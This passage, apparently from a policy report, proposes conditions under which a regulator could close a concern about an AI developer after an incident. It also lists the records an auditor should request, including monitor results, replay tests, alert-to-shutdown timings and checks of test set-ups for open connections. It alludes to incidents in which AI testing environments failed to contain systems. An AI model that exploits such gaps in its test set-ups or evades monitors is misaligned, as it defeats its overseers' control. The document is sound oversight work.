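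A regulator of AI developers could close a concern when four conditions are met. First, the corrective action has a recorded effective date. Second, the developer has since done enough comparable work that it would have had about three such incidents at the old rate or, for rarer failures, has passed direct tests of the safeguard. Third, someone outside the team that made the change has checked a sample of the results. Fourth, no incident with the same cause has happened since that date. If one happens after closure, the regulator should reopen the concern instead of starting a new one, so that the earlier remedy remains part of the record.

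These conditions need not stop the developer from working. Most nuclear plants under added oversight keep running, and OpenAI could reasonably resume training on 1 October while a regulator kept its concern open for several months.

### Evidence an auditor should request

NRC inspectors can obtain an operator's procedures, cause analyses, performance figures and lists of problems since the last team inspection before they arrive. An auditor at an AI developer needs similar records, and some that are specific to AI:

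1. The timeline and cause analysis of the original incident, including causes that investigators considered and rejected.
2. Each corrective action, with its owner, its due date, the dates on which it was completed and took effect, and the reason for any delay or cancellation.
3. The measure of success that the developer chose before the action took effect.
4. The amount of comparable activity before and after, with every pause marked.
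5. All later incidents and near misses with the same cause, with dates of occurrence and discovery and the search that found each one.
6. Results from running the current monitors on logs from before the change.
7. Verification records for a sample of test set-ups that the auditor has chosen at random, including those at outside partners.
8. Full results of any replay tests, with the number of runs, every model tested and any changes to the scenarios.
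9. The time of each alert, of the staff's decision and of any shutdown.
10. Reports by outside reviewers, with the terms of their access and a list of the repairs they verified.

Companies under pressure tend to start repairs before deciding how they will judge them, so the measure of success is the record most likely to be missing. An auditor can still set a measure for the coming period, but should start counting from the date it is set. An auditor with little time should begin with the sample of test set-ups. Checking 30 of them takes a few days, and a single open connection would show that the remedy for the most common failure of 2026 was not yet reliable.
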